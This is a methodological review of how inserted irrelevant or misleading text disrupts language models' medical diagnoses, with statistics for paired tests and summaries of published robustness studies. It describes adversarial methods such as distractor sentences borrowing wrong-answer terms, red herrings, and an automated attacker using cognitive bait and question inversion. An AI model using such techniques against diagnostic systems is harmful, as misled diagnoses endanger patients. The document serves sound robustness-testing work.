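The ranking of the same competitors can also depend on whether the correct disease must come first or only appear in the list. Shujaat, Riaz and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of Large Language Models Across Diagnostic Tasks*, reviewed 16 studies of diseases of the mouth and jaw. In one, ChatGPT-4 included the correct disease among three suggestions in 80.18% of cases and specialists did so in 86.64%, a gap of about 6 points. ChatGPT-4 put it first in 61.80% of cases and specialists in 82.28%, a gap of about 20 points. In another study, with 300 cases, specialists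 put the correct disease first more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro (61% to 55%), but Gemini included it in the top three more often (82% to 76%). The second study's overall comparisons were not statistically significant at either cutoff, so the reversal may be due to chance.

Long cutoffs also reward guessing. A model that put DDXPlus's 49 diseases in random order would have a hit rate of k ÷ 49:

| Cutoff | Hit rate of a random order |
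|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 3 | 6% |
| 5 | 10% |
| 10 | 20% |
| 49 | 100% |

Suppose a model has a clean hit rate of 90% at cutoff 10, and an insertion reduces the model to guessing at random among 49 diseases. Its hit rate would still be about 20%, so disruption would be 70 points, not 90. A model that always listed the ten most common diseases would do better than 20%, because the diseases are not equally frequent. The tester can calculate this baseline from the records. A chat model that can name any disease would almost never guess correctly at random, so its results are comparable with an encoder model's only if it chooses from the same 49 diseases.

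*CLEAR* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on multiple-choice questions that paired the correct answer with a varying number of wrong ones, and found that the number of options affected accuracy. The test scores one answer per question rather than a ranked list. It also uses *k* for the number of wrong options, so a larger *k* makes the task harder, whereas a larger cutoff in a ranked list makes a hit easier.

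| Wrong options on MedQA | Average accuracy | Random guessing | Accuracy corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.6% | 50% | 53% |
| 2 | 67.5% | 33% | 51% |
| 3 | 62.0% | 25% | 49% |
| 4 | 57.4% | 20% | 47% |

The last column applies the formula (accuracy − guessing rate) ÷ (1 − guessing rate) to the published averages. It assumes that a model either identifies the correct answer or picks at random. Corrected this way, accuracy falls by about 6 points instead of 19, so most of the published decline could come from fewer correct guesses. Real models probably exclude some options, so the correction is approximate. The remaining decline is still a reason to use the same candidates for every model and for both versions of a text.

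The tester should choose the main cutoff before running the model and report results at the other cutoffs alongside it. Otherwise the tester can easily pick whichever cutoff shows the most or the least disruption.

### Paired cases and confidence intervals

Every case appears twice, once clean and once altered, so the analysis should compare each case with itself. McNemar's test does this for hits and misses. It ignores the cases whose status stayed the same and asks whether losses outnumber gains by more than chance would explain. With *b* hits lost and *c* hits gained, the test statistic is:

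(b − c)² ÷ (b + c)

A value above 3.84 corresponds to a p-value below 0.05. When *b* + *c* is small, the tester should use the exact version, which treats each changed case as a coin toss. At cutoff 1, the ten cases include two losses and one gain. Three coin tosses always split at least that unevenly, so the p-value is 1 and the 10-point disruption is no evidence that losses are more likely than gains.

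A 95% confidence interval shows the range of disruptions compatible with the data. A common approximation is:

(b − c) ÷ n ± 1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)² ÷ n) ÷ n

If the pattern in the ten cases held across 200 cases, disruption would be 10 points at both cutoffs. At cutoff 1, there would be 40 losses and 20 gains, giving a statistic of 6.7, a p-value of about 0.01 and an interval of 2.5 to 17.5 points. At cutoff 5, there would be 20 losses and no gains, giving a statistic of 20 and an interval of 5.8 to 14.2 points. The result at cutoff 5 is more certain because no gains offset the losses.

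*MedDialBench* applied McNemar's test to each of five models separately. Patients who fabricated symptoms were the only kind of difficult patient that significantly lowered accuracy in all five. The benchmark scores whether the diagnosis is correct, but McNemar's test works equally well for hits at any cutoff. It doesn't work for mean reciprocal rank or displacement, because they aren't yes-or-no outcomes.

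For those measures, the tester can use a bootstrap. A program draws *n* cases at random from the test set, allowing repeats, and recalculates the measure. It does this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. The program has to draw whole cases, keeping the clean and altered versions of each together. If a case has several inserted sentences or several runs, these must stay together too, because ten versions of one patient contain less information than ten patients.

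*Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (Nkansah, Plotnitskaya and colleagues, 2026) used 10,000 such draws to compare Doctorina, a commercial diagnostic system, with other models on 150 synthetic consultations in Polish. Doctorina put the correct disease first in 17 cases where the chat model Kimi K3 did not, and Kimi K3 did so in 12 cases where Doctorina did not. The difference was 3.3 percentage points, with an interval of −4.0 to 10.0, so 150 paired cases are too few to establish a difference that small. An insertion test of similar size would probably miss a 3-point disruption.

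### How much a list changes without any insertion

A chat model usually picks each word partly at random, so the correct disease's rank can change between two runs on the same text. Bridges, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Computerized diagnostic decision support systems*, gave ChatGPT-4 the same prompts five times for 201 cases, asking it to imagine two experts agreeing on a ranked list. The hit rate at 10 stayed between 69.1% and 72.1%, and mean reciprocal rank between 0.422 and 0.440. Individual cases were far less stable: in the second run, the correct disease's rank improved in 64 cases, worsened in 58 and stayed the same in 79. Some ranks changed by more than 40 places.

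A tester who had added an itchy scalp before the second run might have blamed it for all 58 falls. The hit rate would have changed little, because most of the gains and losses cancelled out. Random variation therefore affects the two main measures differently. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of a hit on each of 100 cases in every run, and the insertion has no effect. The clean run produces about 80 hits. In the altered run, about 16 of these become misses, and about 16 of the 20 misses become hits. Disruption is about zero, as it should be, but the attack success rate is 20%.

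To correct for this, the tester runs the clean text twice and calculates the same loss rate between the two clean runs. If that rate is 20% and the attack success rate is 30%, only about 10 percentage points are due to the insertion. The control sentence needs the same comparison. With a fixed budget, testing more cases usually measures disruption better than running each case more times, but any claim about a particular patient requires repeated runs.

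How much a system's diagnoses vary between runs depends on the task. Nkansah and colleagues ran Doctorina twice on 150 cases, and in 22 of them it ranked the correct disease first in one run but not the other. Doctorina and Kimi K3 differed in this way in 29 cases. Excluding technical failures, the two Doctorina runs differed in 17 of 143 cases. Doctorina also questioned each simulated patient, so different questions may have led to different diagnoses. A model that reads a fixed note should vary less.

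In *The Reliability of LLMs for Medical Diagnosis* (2025), Gemini and ChatGPT gave the same diagnosis in every repeated trial of 52 synthetic cases. But the study compared single diagnoses, and a stable first choice doesn't rule out changes further down a list.

High accuracy doesn't guarantee stability either. In *A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility*, Shyr, Ren and colleagues (2025) ran three models 100 times on each combination of case and prompt, using 518 exam questions and 90 patients with rare diseases. Diagnostic accuracy did not correlate with consistency, either under one prompt or across different prompts. They measured how similar the full responses were in meaning, not how far a disease moved in rank, so their result can't be used to estimate expected rank displacement. Testers still need to repeat the clean runs even when a model scores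 well.

The overlap measure needs a similar correction. *Challenges of Auditing* (2026) compared health answers obtained through different ways of accessing the same model, with three runs of each. The method carries over to insertions:

1. Run the clean text three times and average the overlap of the three possible pairs.
2. Do the same for the altered text.
3. Average the overlap of the nine pairs that combine a clean run with an altered one.
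4. Subtract the result of step 3 from the mean of steps 1 and 2.

If the clean runs overlap by 0.70, the altered runs by 0.66 and the mixed pairs by 0.55, the insertion accounts for a loss of 0.13, which is the average of the first two figures minus the third. A Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which uses the size and direction of each case's difference, can check whether the loss is consistent across cases.

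An encoder model in normal use does not choose words at random, so it gives the same text practically the same scores every time. One run per text is enough, but the confidence interval is still needed because a different sample of patients would give a different result.

### Matching free-text disease names

The simplest way to match a chat model's disease names to the 49 in DDXPlus is to give the model that list and tell it to copy the names exactly. In *H-DDx*, where 22 models were free to use their own words, their 80,300 diagnoses included 4,905 different names.

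*H-DDx* matched these names to codes in ICD-10, an international classification of diseases. A search program found the codes closest in meaning to each name, and a language model then picked the best one. On 101 names that clinicians had already coded, the search alone was right 71.3% of the time, and adding the language model raised this to 93.1%. Lim and colleagues, who built *H-DDx*, coded each distinct name once and used that code for every model. This is especially useful in an insertion test, because the same name can't count as correct before the insertion and wrong after it.

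A language model that judges each answer afresh offers no such protection. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), automated judges scored three diagnoses 30 times each. The scores varied little overall, with a standard deviation of about 10% of the mean, but some diagnoses were split equally between scores of 3 and 4. If 4 were the threshold for a match, such a diagnosis would count as a match in only half the runs. Human judges can also disagree. In *DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4 are comparable in a complex diagnostic challenge*, by Chan, Xu and Lv (2025), two raters gave the same score in 72 of 100 cases, which is moderate agreement after allowing for chance.

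The strictness of the match is a separate decision, and published rules differ:

| Source | What counts as a match |
|---|---|
| *MedReaMM* (2026) | Two separate scores: the same ICD-11 code, or similarity in meaning above 0.85 |
| *Simulating Viva Voce Examinations to Evaluate Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) | Separate exact and approximate scores; the approximate one also accepts a broader code, a listed alternative diagnosis or similarity above 0.8 |
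| *Evaluating Multiple LLM Generations with Validated Task Coverage* (2026) | The same entry in UMLS, a large catalogue of medical concepts; the model looks up the entry itself |

A loose rule can hide disruption. ICD-10 puts stable and unstable angina in the same category, so if an inserted symptom made a model replace one with the other, a rule that accepts the broader code would record no change, even though unstable angina is an emergency. A very strict rule can count a change of wording as a lost diagnosis, for example when the model writes "pulmonary embolism" for the clean text and "pulmonary thromboembolism" for the altered one. Reporting results under both a strict and a loose rule shows how much the measured disruption depends on the rule.

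*H-DDx* gives partial credit for related diagnoses. It expands each disease to include every ICD-10 category above it, then measures how well the model's expanded set agrees with the reference set. For a patient with influenza, another respiratory infection earns some credit and migraine earns almost none. Under this measure, MediPhi, a small medical model, moved from 20th of 22 models to second. But all 22 scores lay between 0.29 and 0.37, so small differences could change a model's place considerably. The measure also ignores the order of the diagnoses, so it can supplement rank displacement but not replace it.

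The tester should also decide in advance how to handle duplicate names and multiple correct diagnoses. If a list contains both "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction", the tester should merge them before counting ranks, since the duplicate would push every later disease down a place. When a patient has more than one correct diagnosis, *Simulating Viva Voce Examinations* counts a success if the model finds any of them, whereas Chan and colleagues counted two cases as failures because DeepSeek-R1 gave only one of two final diagnoses. For an insertion test, tracking each correct disease's rank separately is the clearest option.

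### Lists of unequal length

Chan and colleagues' comparison shows how list length can distort a result. DeepSeek-R1's lists averaged 11.9 diseases and GPT-4's averaged 9.0. Their final diagnoses were correct about equally often, in 35% of cases for DeepSeek-R1 and 39% for GPT-4. GPT-4's shorter lists included the correct disease more often, in 64% of cases compared with 48%. DeepSeek-R1 ranked the correct disease higher on average, at 1.8 compared with 2.5, but this average covers only lists that contained the disease, so the cases DeepSeek-R1 missed did not count against it. The GPT-4 figures also come from an earlier study of 70 cases, so the models were not tested on the same patients.

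In an insertion test, averaging the ranks of only the listed diseases can make greater damage look smaller. In the ten cases, this average rises from 2.33 to 3.22 after insertion. If case I's disease had dropped off the list instead of falling to ninth, the average after insertion would have been 2.50. Counting a missing disease as 11th prevents this.

The tester should ask for exactly ten different diseases and cut longer lists at ten. If a model lists only six, a missing disease still counts as 11th. An encoder model ranks all 49 diseases, so any disease it ranks below tenth also counts as 11th. Otherwise, a disease could fall 40 places in an encoder model's ranking but at most ten in a chat model's. A score threshold such as that of Sadi and colleagues produces lists of varying length, so the tester should ignore it and rank the diseases by score.

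An inserted symptom can also change the length of a chat model's list or stop the model from producing one. In one of Nkansah and colleagues' two runs, Doctorina failed to give a technically valid diagnosis in 5 of 150 cases. Dropping such a case from only the altered results would break the pairing, and dropping it from both the original and altered results would hide a failure that the inserted symptom may have caused. The main analysis should therefore count the case as a miss, and a second analysis should leave out the whole pair.

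## Testing with irrelevant material

Adding an irrelevant sentence should not change the correct disease's rank on the list of suggested diagnoses. Researchers have mostly tested chat models with exam questions that call for one answer. When an inserted sentence turns a correct answer into a wrong one, that corresponds to losing a hit at cutoff 1, where only the top diagnosis counts. These tests don't measure where the correct disease would have ranked on a longer list.

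### Sentences that borrow a term from a wrong answer

Vishwanath, Alyakin and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are easily distracted*, built MedDistractQA by adding one sentence to each multiple-choice question in MedQA. They took a medical term from one of the wrong options and had GPT-4o write a sentence that used the term but had no diagnostic value. In the "nonliteral" version, the term has a non-medical meaning, as in "The patient's zodiac sign is Cancer." In the "bystander" version, the condition affects a person or animal other than the patient, such as an aunt's fish that had a heart attack.

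In one published example, a 46-year-old man is lying on the floor outside his apartment. He is drowsy, smells of alcohol, slurs his speech and walks unsteadily, but his blood alcohol is only 0.04%. The answer options are hypoglycaemia (low blood sugar) and intoxication with alcohol, cannabis or a benzodiazepine (a sedative). According to the added sentence, the patient's aunt has a friend who often carries candy because of low blood sugar. GPT-4o wrongly chose hypoglycaemia and listed the candy as supporting evidence.

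The friend would carry candy whatever was wrong with the patient, so the sentence shouldn't make any option more likely. But it describes hypoglycaemia, one of the wrong options, in different words. Language models learn which words and ideas tend to occur together, so the mention can make them more likely to choose hypoglycaemia even though the patient isn't the one who has it. Nothing else in the question mentions blood sugar, so there is no reading that would rule hypoglycaemia out.

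The exam format may add to the effect. In another example, a six-year-old boy has painful urination and red urine, and the question is what kind of virus is responsible. The added sentence is a joke about a mystery novel with a plot as twisted as single-stranded DNA. GPT-4o called the joke a "hint" and chose the virus with single-stranded DNA, while noting that the virus it had identified doesn't usually infect the urinary tract. Treating every sentence as a clue makes some sense in an exam, where examiners choose what to include, but much less in a hospital note, so models might ignore the same joke there.

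The table shows the average drop in accuracy, in percentage points. Open-source models are those that anyone can download.

| Type of model | Number of models | Nonliteral sentence | Bystander sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| General, open-source | 18 | 10.9 | 10.6 |
| Medical, open-source | 3 | 10.0 | 9.0 |
| Proprietary | 8 | 3.8 | 3.7 |

Individual models lost between 1.3 and 17.9 points. Models that did better on the original questions generally lost less, and original accuracy accounted for about half of the variation in losses. This may explain much of the advantage of proprietary models. Medical training made no significant difference overall, but its effect varied between two medical versions of the same small model, Llama-3-8B. The added sentences affected Meerkat significantly less than the original Llama, and UltraMedical slightly more, though possibly by chance.

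Scores on diagnosis questions fell by 10.1 points on average, one of the largest drops of any category. The average drop across all models and questions was about 9 points.

In *Evaluating the performance and fragility of large language models on the self-assessment*, Vishwanath, Alyakin and colleagues (2025) added nonliteral sentences to 2,904 multiple-choice questions that neurosurgeons use to prepare for their board exams. All 28 models lost accuracy. The drop ranged from 5.6 to 20.4 percentage points among general open-source models and from 1.4 to 6.7 among proprietary ones. Six models passed on the original questions, but one of them failed when the sentences were added.

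General open-source models lost more points on neuropathology than on most other subjects. A high starting score doesn't explain this, because models also did well on fundamentals and lost less there. The researchers suggest that neuropathology uses many words with more than one meaning, which would be consistent with the borrowed term contributing to the loss. The exam covers far more than diagnosis, so the 20.4-point drop doesn't measure how often models lost a correct diagnosis.

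Relevant text can also lower a model's accuracy. In the MedDistractQA study, Vishwanath and colleagues tested retrieval by having a program find the paragraph of *Harrison's Principles of Internal Medicine* closest in meaning to each question and add it to the model's input. Most models did worse, with changes in accuracy ranging from −10.3 to +1.9 points. The average loss was slightly smaller than with the distracting sentences.

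Models that lost more to distraction also tended to lose more to retrieval, but the relationship was weak, with one loss accounting for only 17% to 18% of the variation in the other. Paragraphs that matched the question less closely did no more harm than the best match, so poor matching is unlikely to be the whole explanation. If a system uses retrieval, the tester should run the insertion test with retrieval on and off, because an inserted symptom could change which paragraph the system retrieves and thereby alter the suggested diagnoses.

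### Everyday details without medical terms

Models also lose accuracy when the added text contains no medical terms. In *Understanding the limitations of medical reasoning in large language models*, Cai, Wang and colleagues at Amazon (2025) tested this on 512 diagnostic cases from MedQA. They removed the answer options and asked each model for a single diagnosis in its own words. For each case, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a chat model from Anthropic, wrote ten "red herrings", or sentences about the patient's hobbies, job or home life. The researchers inserted these at random sentence breaks. A clinician reviewed the red herrings for 51 randomly chosen cases and judged all of them irrelevant to the diagnosis.

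The researchers also made two versions of the original cases that changed the writing style, one with common medical abbreviations and one in informal language with fillers such as "um". Each version differed from the original in only one way, so the results separate the effect of the red herrings from the effect of writing style. The table shows the average accuracy over three runs.

| Model | Original | Red herrings | Abbreviations | Informal style |
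|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 80.9% | 79.4% | 79.0% | 78.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.6% | 70.5% | 72.8% | 72.7% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 62.6% | 59.1% | 62.5% | 60.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 61.0% | 57.8% | 59.1% | 58.3% |
| MedGemma-27B | 58.7% | 56.3% | 55.6% | 55.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 41.0% | 36.2% | 37.0% | 37.7% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 40.5% | 34.9% | 36.9% | 37.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38.9% | 29.5% | 35.9% | 35.5% |
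| MedGemma-4B | 35.0% | 28.6% | 33.7% | 36.3% |

Red herrings lowered accuracy by 4.3 points on average, about twice as much as abbreviations or the informal style, which each lowered it by about 2.1 points. The largest drop in the study was 9.4 points, for Llama 3.1 8B with red herrings. For MedGemma-27B and gpt-oss-120b, abbreviations and the informal style each lowered accuracy more than red herrings did.

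The drop from red herrings was statistically significant in six of the nine models, but not in gpt-oss-120b, DeepSeek-R1 or MedGemma-27B. The researchers used a test that treats the original and altered cases as unrelated, so it could miss small drops that McNemar's test would detect. But they also appear to have counted three runs of one case as three separate cases when calculating the published p-values, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

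*The Reliability of LLMs for Medical Diagnosis* reports larger effects from a much smaller test. Gemini 2.0 Flash and ChatGPT-4o, which had given the same diagnosis in every repeated trial, received ten of the 52 cases again with irrelevant details. *The Reliability of LLMs for Medical Diagnosis* groups these details into six categories:

- figurative or humorous language, such as pain "like stepping on a Lego barefoot"
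- beliefs about alternative medicine, such as cider vinegar as a universal cure
- personal claims, such as predicting rain from joint pain
- cultural references, such as a yoga retreat in Sedona
- the patient's manner, such as sighing throughout the consultation
- hobbies and other lifestyle details, such as collecting teacups

Gemini changed its diagnosis in four of the ten cases and ChatGPT in three. With so few cases, the 95% confidence intervals are about 12% to 74% for Gemini and 7% to 65% for ChatGPT, so the study cannot show which model is more easily distracted. These counts include any change of diagnosis, whether or not the original was correct.

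Some of the details weren't clearly irrelevant. One patient described chest pain as a balloon popping, which could suggest a sudden event such as a collapsed lung. Another believed high cholesterol is a myth, and a doctor might reasonably wonder whether that patient takes the prescribed tablets.

### A 94% failure rate from combined attacks

Pan, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine*, report a far higher figure. They tested 16 models on MedQA, kept 100 questions that each model had answered correctly, and used an automated attacker to alter them. In a typical model, 94% of the correct answers became wrong. Even the most resistant model, o4-mini, got 69% wrong.

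The attacker had six tools:

| Tool | What it does |
|---|---|
| Narrative distraction | Adds an irrelevant detail, such as a relative's or pet's diagnosis |
| Cognitive bait | Adds three sentences that favour a wrong answer, for example by calling it common |
| Choice expansion | Adds plausible wrong options, for a total of eight or nine |
| Answer negation | Replaces the correct option with one such as "none of the options are correct" |
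| Question inversion | Asks, for example, which treatment is *not* the best |
| Physiological impossibility | Inserts an impossible value, such as a temperature of 48 °C, and makes spotting it the correct answer |

Only narrative distraction resembles inserting an irrelevant sentence, because answer negation, question inversion and physiological impossibility all change which option is correct. A model that gives its original answer to an inverted question has failed to follow the new question, which is a different error from being misled by an irrelevant symptom.

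The attacker also had up to five rounds to get a wrong answer from the model, and it stopped at the first one. It could read the model's earlier responses and try new tools, alone or combined. As in MedFuzz, repeated attempts raise the failure rate. Question inversion by itself caused failures in 60% of cases on average. If attempts were independent, three at that rate would produce at least one failure in about 94% of cases, but the real attempts were not independent.

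The denominators also differ. Pan and colleagues' 94% is an attack success rate, whereas the 9.4-point drop for Llama 3.1 8B is a share of all cases. Llama originally diagnosed 38.9% of cases correctly, so its net loss was about 24% relative to that baseline. The equivalent figure for gpt-oss-120b is about 2%. These percentages are fairer to compare with the 94%, although they still come from a single fixed set of insertions.

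Pan and colleagues also attacked the six best models on 192 open-ended health questions from HealthBench, using only narrative distraction, cognitive bait and physiological impossibility. Each attack rewrote the question once, and the average failure rate was 76%. But the attacker chose a grading criterion that the model's first response had met, then rewrote the question to make the model violate it. A response could fail by omitting a piece of advice, so the failure rate doesn't measure how often the models dropped a diagnosis.

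### Which features do the damage

Cai and colleagues varied the number and arrangement of the red herrings for two models. The table gives each model's accuracy.

| Added text | Llama 3.1 8B | Mixtral 8x7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.9% | 40.5% |
| Ten sentences replaced by blank space | 39.0% | 39.9% |
| One sentence | 35.4% | 38.8% |
| Five scattered sentences | 29.2% | 35.7% |
| Ten scattered sentences | 29.5% | 34.9% |
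| Ten sentences in one block | 32.9% | 36.9% |

Adding blank space had almost no effect, so the content of the sentences probably matters more than their length. The comparison isn't decisive, because a model's software can encode a long run of spaces compactly, so the model has much less to process than it would with ten sentences. Scrambled or meaningless words of the same length would be a stricter control.

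Most of the drop came from the first five sentences, and the next five added little or nothing. In both models, the drop was more than a third smaller when the same ten sentences were grouped in one block instead of scattered. Scattered sentences separate findings that belong together, and a block of small talk may be easier for a model to ignore than isolated remarks between symptoms and test results.

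Even one everyday sentence cost Llama about 3.5 points, so a test of inserted symptoms on such a model needs the control insertion.

Sentences that share a term with a wrong answer appear to do more harm than everyday sentences. In MedDistractQA, adding one such sentence lowered the scores of general open-source models by about 11 points, roughly three times Llama's loss from one everyday sentence. But MedDistractQA used different models and multiple-choice questions, so the comparison is only suggestive.

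An everyday detail can also mislead a model when it suggests a plausible cause for an illness. In one of Cai and colleagues' cases, a 61-year-old man has kidney failure and mottled feet two weeks after doctors placed a stent through a catheter. The likely cause is cholesterol that broke loose from an artery wall during the procedure. One red herring was that he had renovated his kitchen and chosen granite countertops. Llama 3.1 8B reasoned that granite contains silica and that silica exposure is a risk factor for scleroderma, and concluded that the man had a kidney crisis caused by scleroderma. In its reasoning, gpt-oss-120b noted the countertops, dismissed them as irrelevant and reached the correct diagnosis.

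Silica dust is a risk for people who cut stone, but choosing a countertop involves little exposure. Llama's explanation combines true facts into a story the patient's history doesn't support. Llama also missed about 61% of the original cases, so it might have got this one wrong without the mention of countertops. The example still gives testers a reason to check mentions of jobs, hobbies and travel for accidental links to a disease, even in sentences with no medical terms.

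Stronger models were generally less vulnerable in both groups' experiments. The tested models date from 2025 or earlier, and more capable ones have since appeared, so the drops may be smaller in current models. A general instruction to ignore irrelevant information is unlikely to reduce the drops, since it made no significant difference in MedDistractQA.

None of these insertions gave the patient a real but irrelevant symptom, such as the itchy scalp in the invented case. The borrowed terms had another meaning or described other people, and the red herrings were deliberately non-medical. An itchy scalp is harder to dismiss because it is a medical finding about the patient, but it has no direct link to the leading candidate diagnoses. The existing results therefore don't show whether it would do more or less harm than a countertop.

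### From one answer to a ranked list

The free-form results translate most directly into disruption. If the single diagnosis that Llama 3.1 8B gave is the one it would have ranked first, its 9.4-point drop is its disruption at cutoff 1. Disruption at longer cutoffs depends on how far the correct diseases fell in the ranking. If they all fell from first to second place and nothing else changed, disruption would be zero from cutoff 2 onwards and the mean rank displacement would be 0.094 places. If they all dropped off a list of ten, disruption would be 9.4 points at every cutoff and the mean displacement would be 0.94 places.

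The same single-answer result therefore fits two lists that differ tenfold in displacement. Disruption at longer cutoffs could even exceed 9.4 points, because a disease can drop from third place off the list without changing the first answer. *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* leaves the same uncertainty because EVD-HARNESS, its method for reducing changes when irrelevant text is added, also produces a single diagnosis.

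Multiple-choice results are harder to transfer because the options help the model. In *Green Shielding*, Li, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) found that hiding the options lowered GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy by 22.2% on diagnostic questions from MedQA. The options may also strengthen the effect of a borrowed term. In the candy example, hypoglycaemia was one of four possible answers, whereas a model writing its own list would first have to generate it. The effect could return if the tester gives a chat model the 49 disease names in DDXPlus and tells it to choose from them. A sentence about a neighbour's pneumonia would then match a name in the instructions, so the tester should also run some cases without the list.

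Li and colleagues also directly examined the lists of suggested diagnoses. They took questions that patients had written to an online medical service and had a language model rewrite each one as a neutral medical description, removing personal features but keeping the clinical content. Given the rewritten questions, the models produced shorter lists that had a higher share of plausible diagnoses but covered fewer of the most likely diseases and fewer of the dangerous ones that a doctor must not miss.

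Removing personal material thus improved the lists in one respect and worsened them in another, which a score based on a single answer could not have shown. Adding such material may have the reverse effect, producing a longer list that keeps the correct disease but ranks it lower. The study cannot confirm this, because the rewriting changed several features at once and the reference lists came from other language models rather than from confirmed diagnoses.

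An unreviewed online write-up describes an "irrelevant symptoms attack" on lists of diagnoses from GPT-3.5 and the encoder model ClinicalBERT. It reports how many diseases leave the list, but not whether the correct one falls in rank.

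## Testing with misleading findings

A misleading insertion can favour a decoy diagnosis in three ways. In the note about the woman with pulmonary embolism, it could add a false symptom, such as a cough with green phlegm that she does not have. It could add contradictory evidence, a true finding that fits the correct disease poorly, such as tender ribs. Or it could add someone's wrong opinion, such as "The referring doctor thinks that she has strained a muscle."

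These insertions should change the list of diagnoses by different amounts. An opinion should change it little, because it adds no new finding about the patient. For a true finding, the Bayes calculation shows how much the list should change. A false symptom is the hardest to judge, because a reader who cannot tell that it is false has to treat it as real and may reasonably arrive at a wrong list.

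### False symptoms

In *MedDialBench*, a chat model plays the doctor and questions a simulated patient for up to 20 turns, then gives a single diagnosis. Another model, Claude Opus 4.5, plays the patient, using 8 to 16 facts about the case and a script for how to behave. The 85 cases come from practical medical exams in which actors play patients. The researchers varied five aspects of the patient's behaviour, each in a mild and an extreme form. The table shows the average change in accuracy across five models, in percentage points, compared with a cooperative patient.

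| Aspect | Mild form | Change | Extreme form | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expression | Vague | +0.7 | Incoherent | +2.4 |
| Disclosure | Reluctant | −2.8 | Withholding facts | −9.9 |
| Attitude | Impatient | −6.6 | Dominant | −8.2 |
| Understanding of the illness | Partial | −5.9 | Complete denial | −10.3 |
| Consistency | Occasional contradictions | −3.1 | Fabricating | −22.4 |

Fabrication did more than twice as much damage as any other behaviour. The next table gives the accuracy of each model.

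| Model | Cooperative | Vague | Reluctant | Fabricating | Fabricating and withholding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.6% | 89.4% | 87.1% | 60.0% | 52.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.4% | 81.2% | 80.0% | 63.5% | 47.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.6% | 84.7% | 80.0% | 55.3% | 29.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 74.1% | 69.4% | 68.2% | 54.1% | 38.8% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 69.4% | 72.9% | 64.7% | 49.4% | 32.9% |

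With a fabricating patient, Gemini's correct diagnoses fell from 77 to 51 of the 85 cases, and GPT-5.4's fell from 70 to 54. Measured as disruption at cutoff 1, these losses are about 31 percentage points for Gemini and 19 for GPT-5.4.

Each model interviewed each version of a patient only once, so some of the smaller differences are probably random. Claude, for example, scored 7 points higher with vague patients than with cooperative ones. The researchers also kept only cases that at least one model had diagnosed correctly with a cooperative patient, which could inflate the scores for cooperative patients. But the models scored just as high with vague and incoherent patients, so any inflation is probably small.

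Patients who gave false information still revealed most of the true facts. The share of facts that came out in the conversation fell by only 0.06 on average, compared with 0.08 for patients who withheld facts, yet accuracy fell more than twice as far as it did with withholding. The models mostly had the information they needed, but the false information misled them.

Fabrication also did more harm in combination with other behaviours than expected from their separate effects. Averaged over the five models, accuracy fell to 72% of its starting value with a fabricating patient and 87% with a withholding patient. If the two effects were independent, a patient who did both would reduce accuracy to 63% of its starting value, or about 49%. Actual accuracy was 40%. Incoherent speech did no harm by itself, but patients who were both fabricating and incoherent reduced accuracy to 41%, compared with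 an expected 58% or so. The three combinations without fabrication had roughly the expected effect.

In one case, a 59-year-old man has benign paroxysmal positional vertigo, a harmless inner-ear disorder that causes short spells of dizziness when the head moves. All five models diagnosed it when he only made up details and when he only withheld them. When he did both, four of them diagnosed a transient ischaemic attack, a brief interruption of the blood supply to the brain. He claimed that the spell had lasted 10 to 15 minutes and withheld that it had actually lasted about three minutes and had started when he changed position. Qwen, the only model that still diagnosed vertigo, asked whether the dizziness had begun when he rolled over in bed.

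The correct diagnosis is less certain after the fabrication than the scoring implies. The recorded diagnosis stays the same, and the true facts are available to a model that asks for them, but the models have no physical examinations or laboratory tests to expose a false symptom. The patient with neuroleptic malignant syndrome gave such a convincing account of meningitis that four of the five models diagnosed it. A doctor hearing the same account would have good reason to put meningitis first until tests ruled it out. A ranked list of diagnoses would distinguish a defensible response that puts meningitis first but keeps the correct disease near the top from one that drops the correct disease altogether.

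Some of the fabricating scripts also contain no invented symptom. The man with vertigo, for example, denies vomiting but later admits it, and exaggerates how long the dizziness lasted. The 22-point drop therefore measures the effect of an unreliable account in general. One false sentence in a finished note might do less damage because the patient doesn't keep adding to it, or it might do more because the model can't ask about it.

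### Contradictory evidence

*SUP-MIMIC* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied contradictory evidence without inserting any, using records of real intensive-care patients from MIMIC. For each patient, a model received 448 items of structured data, such as blood tests, vital signs and existing conditions, with measurements taken in the first 24 hours of intensive care. It then had to answer yes or no to whether the patient had a named disease, which was one of 200.

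The records form two kinds of pairs. In the divergence task, two patients look alike on the 20 items that best predict the disease, but only one patient has it. To get both right, a model has to detect the few details that contradict the overall impression. In the convergence task, both patients have the disease but look very different, so at least one of them may not look like a typical case. A model gets credit for a pair only if it answers correctly for both patients. Random guessing would get 50% of answers and 25% of pairs right.

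| Model | Divergence, single patients | Divergence, pairs | Convergence, single patients | Convergence, pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 67.7% | 36.6% | 51.7% | 29.9% |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-8B (medical) | 60.2% | 33.4% | 50.6% | 39.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61.8% | 30.0% | 48.3% | 32.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 60.7% | 30.5% | 52.9% | 29.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57.4% | 31.3% | 40.6% | 28.2% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 58.1% | 20.4% | 36.6% | 22.1% |

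Even GPT-4o, which did best on similar patients, got little more than a third of those pairs right. If its two divergence figures cover the same pairs, it gave both patients the same answer about 62% of the time. Five of the 13 models did worse than random guessing on these pairs. They mostly answered "no", which is correct only for the patient without the disease. Across all 13 models, accuracy was 23% to 50% for patients with the disease and 69% to 85% for those without it.

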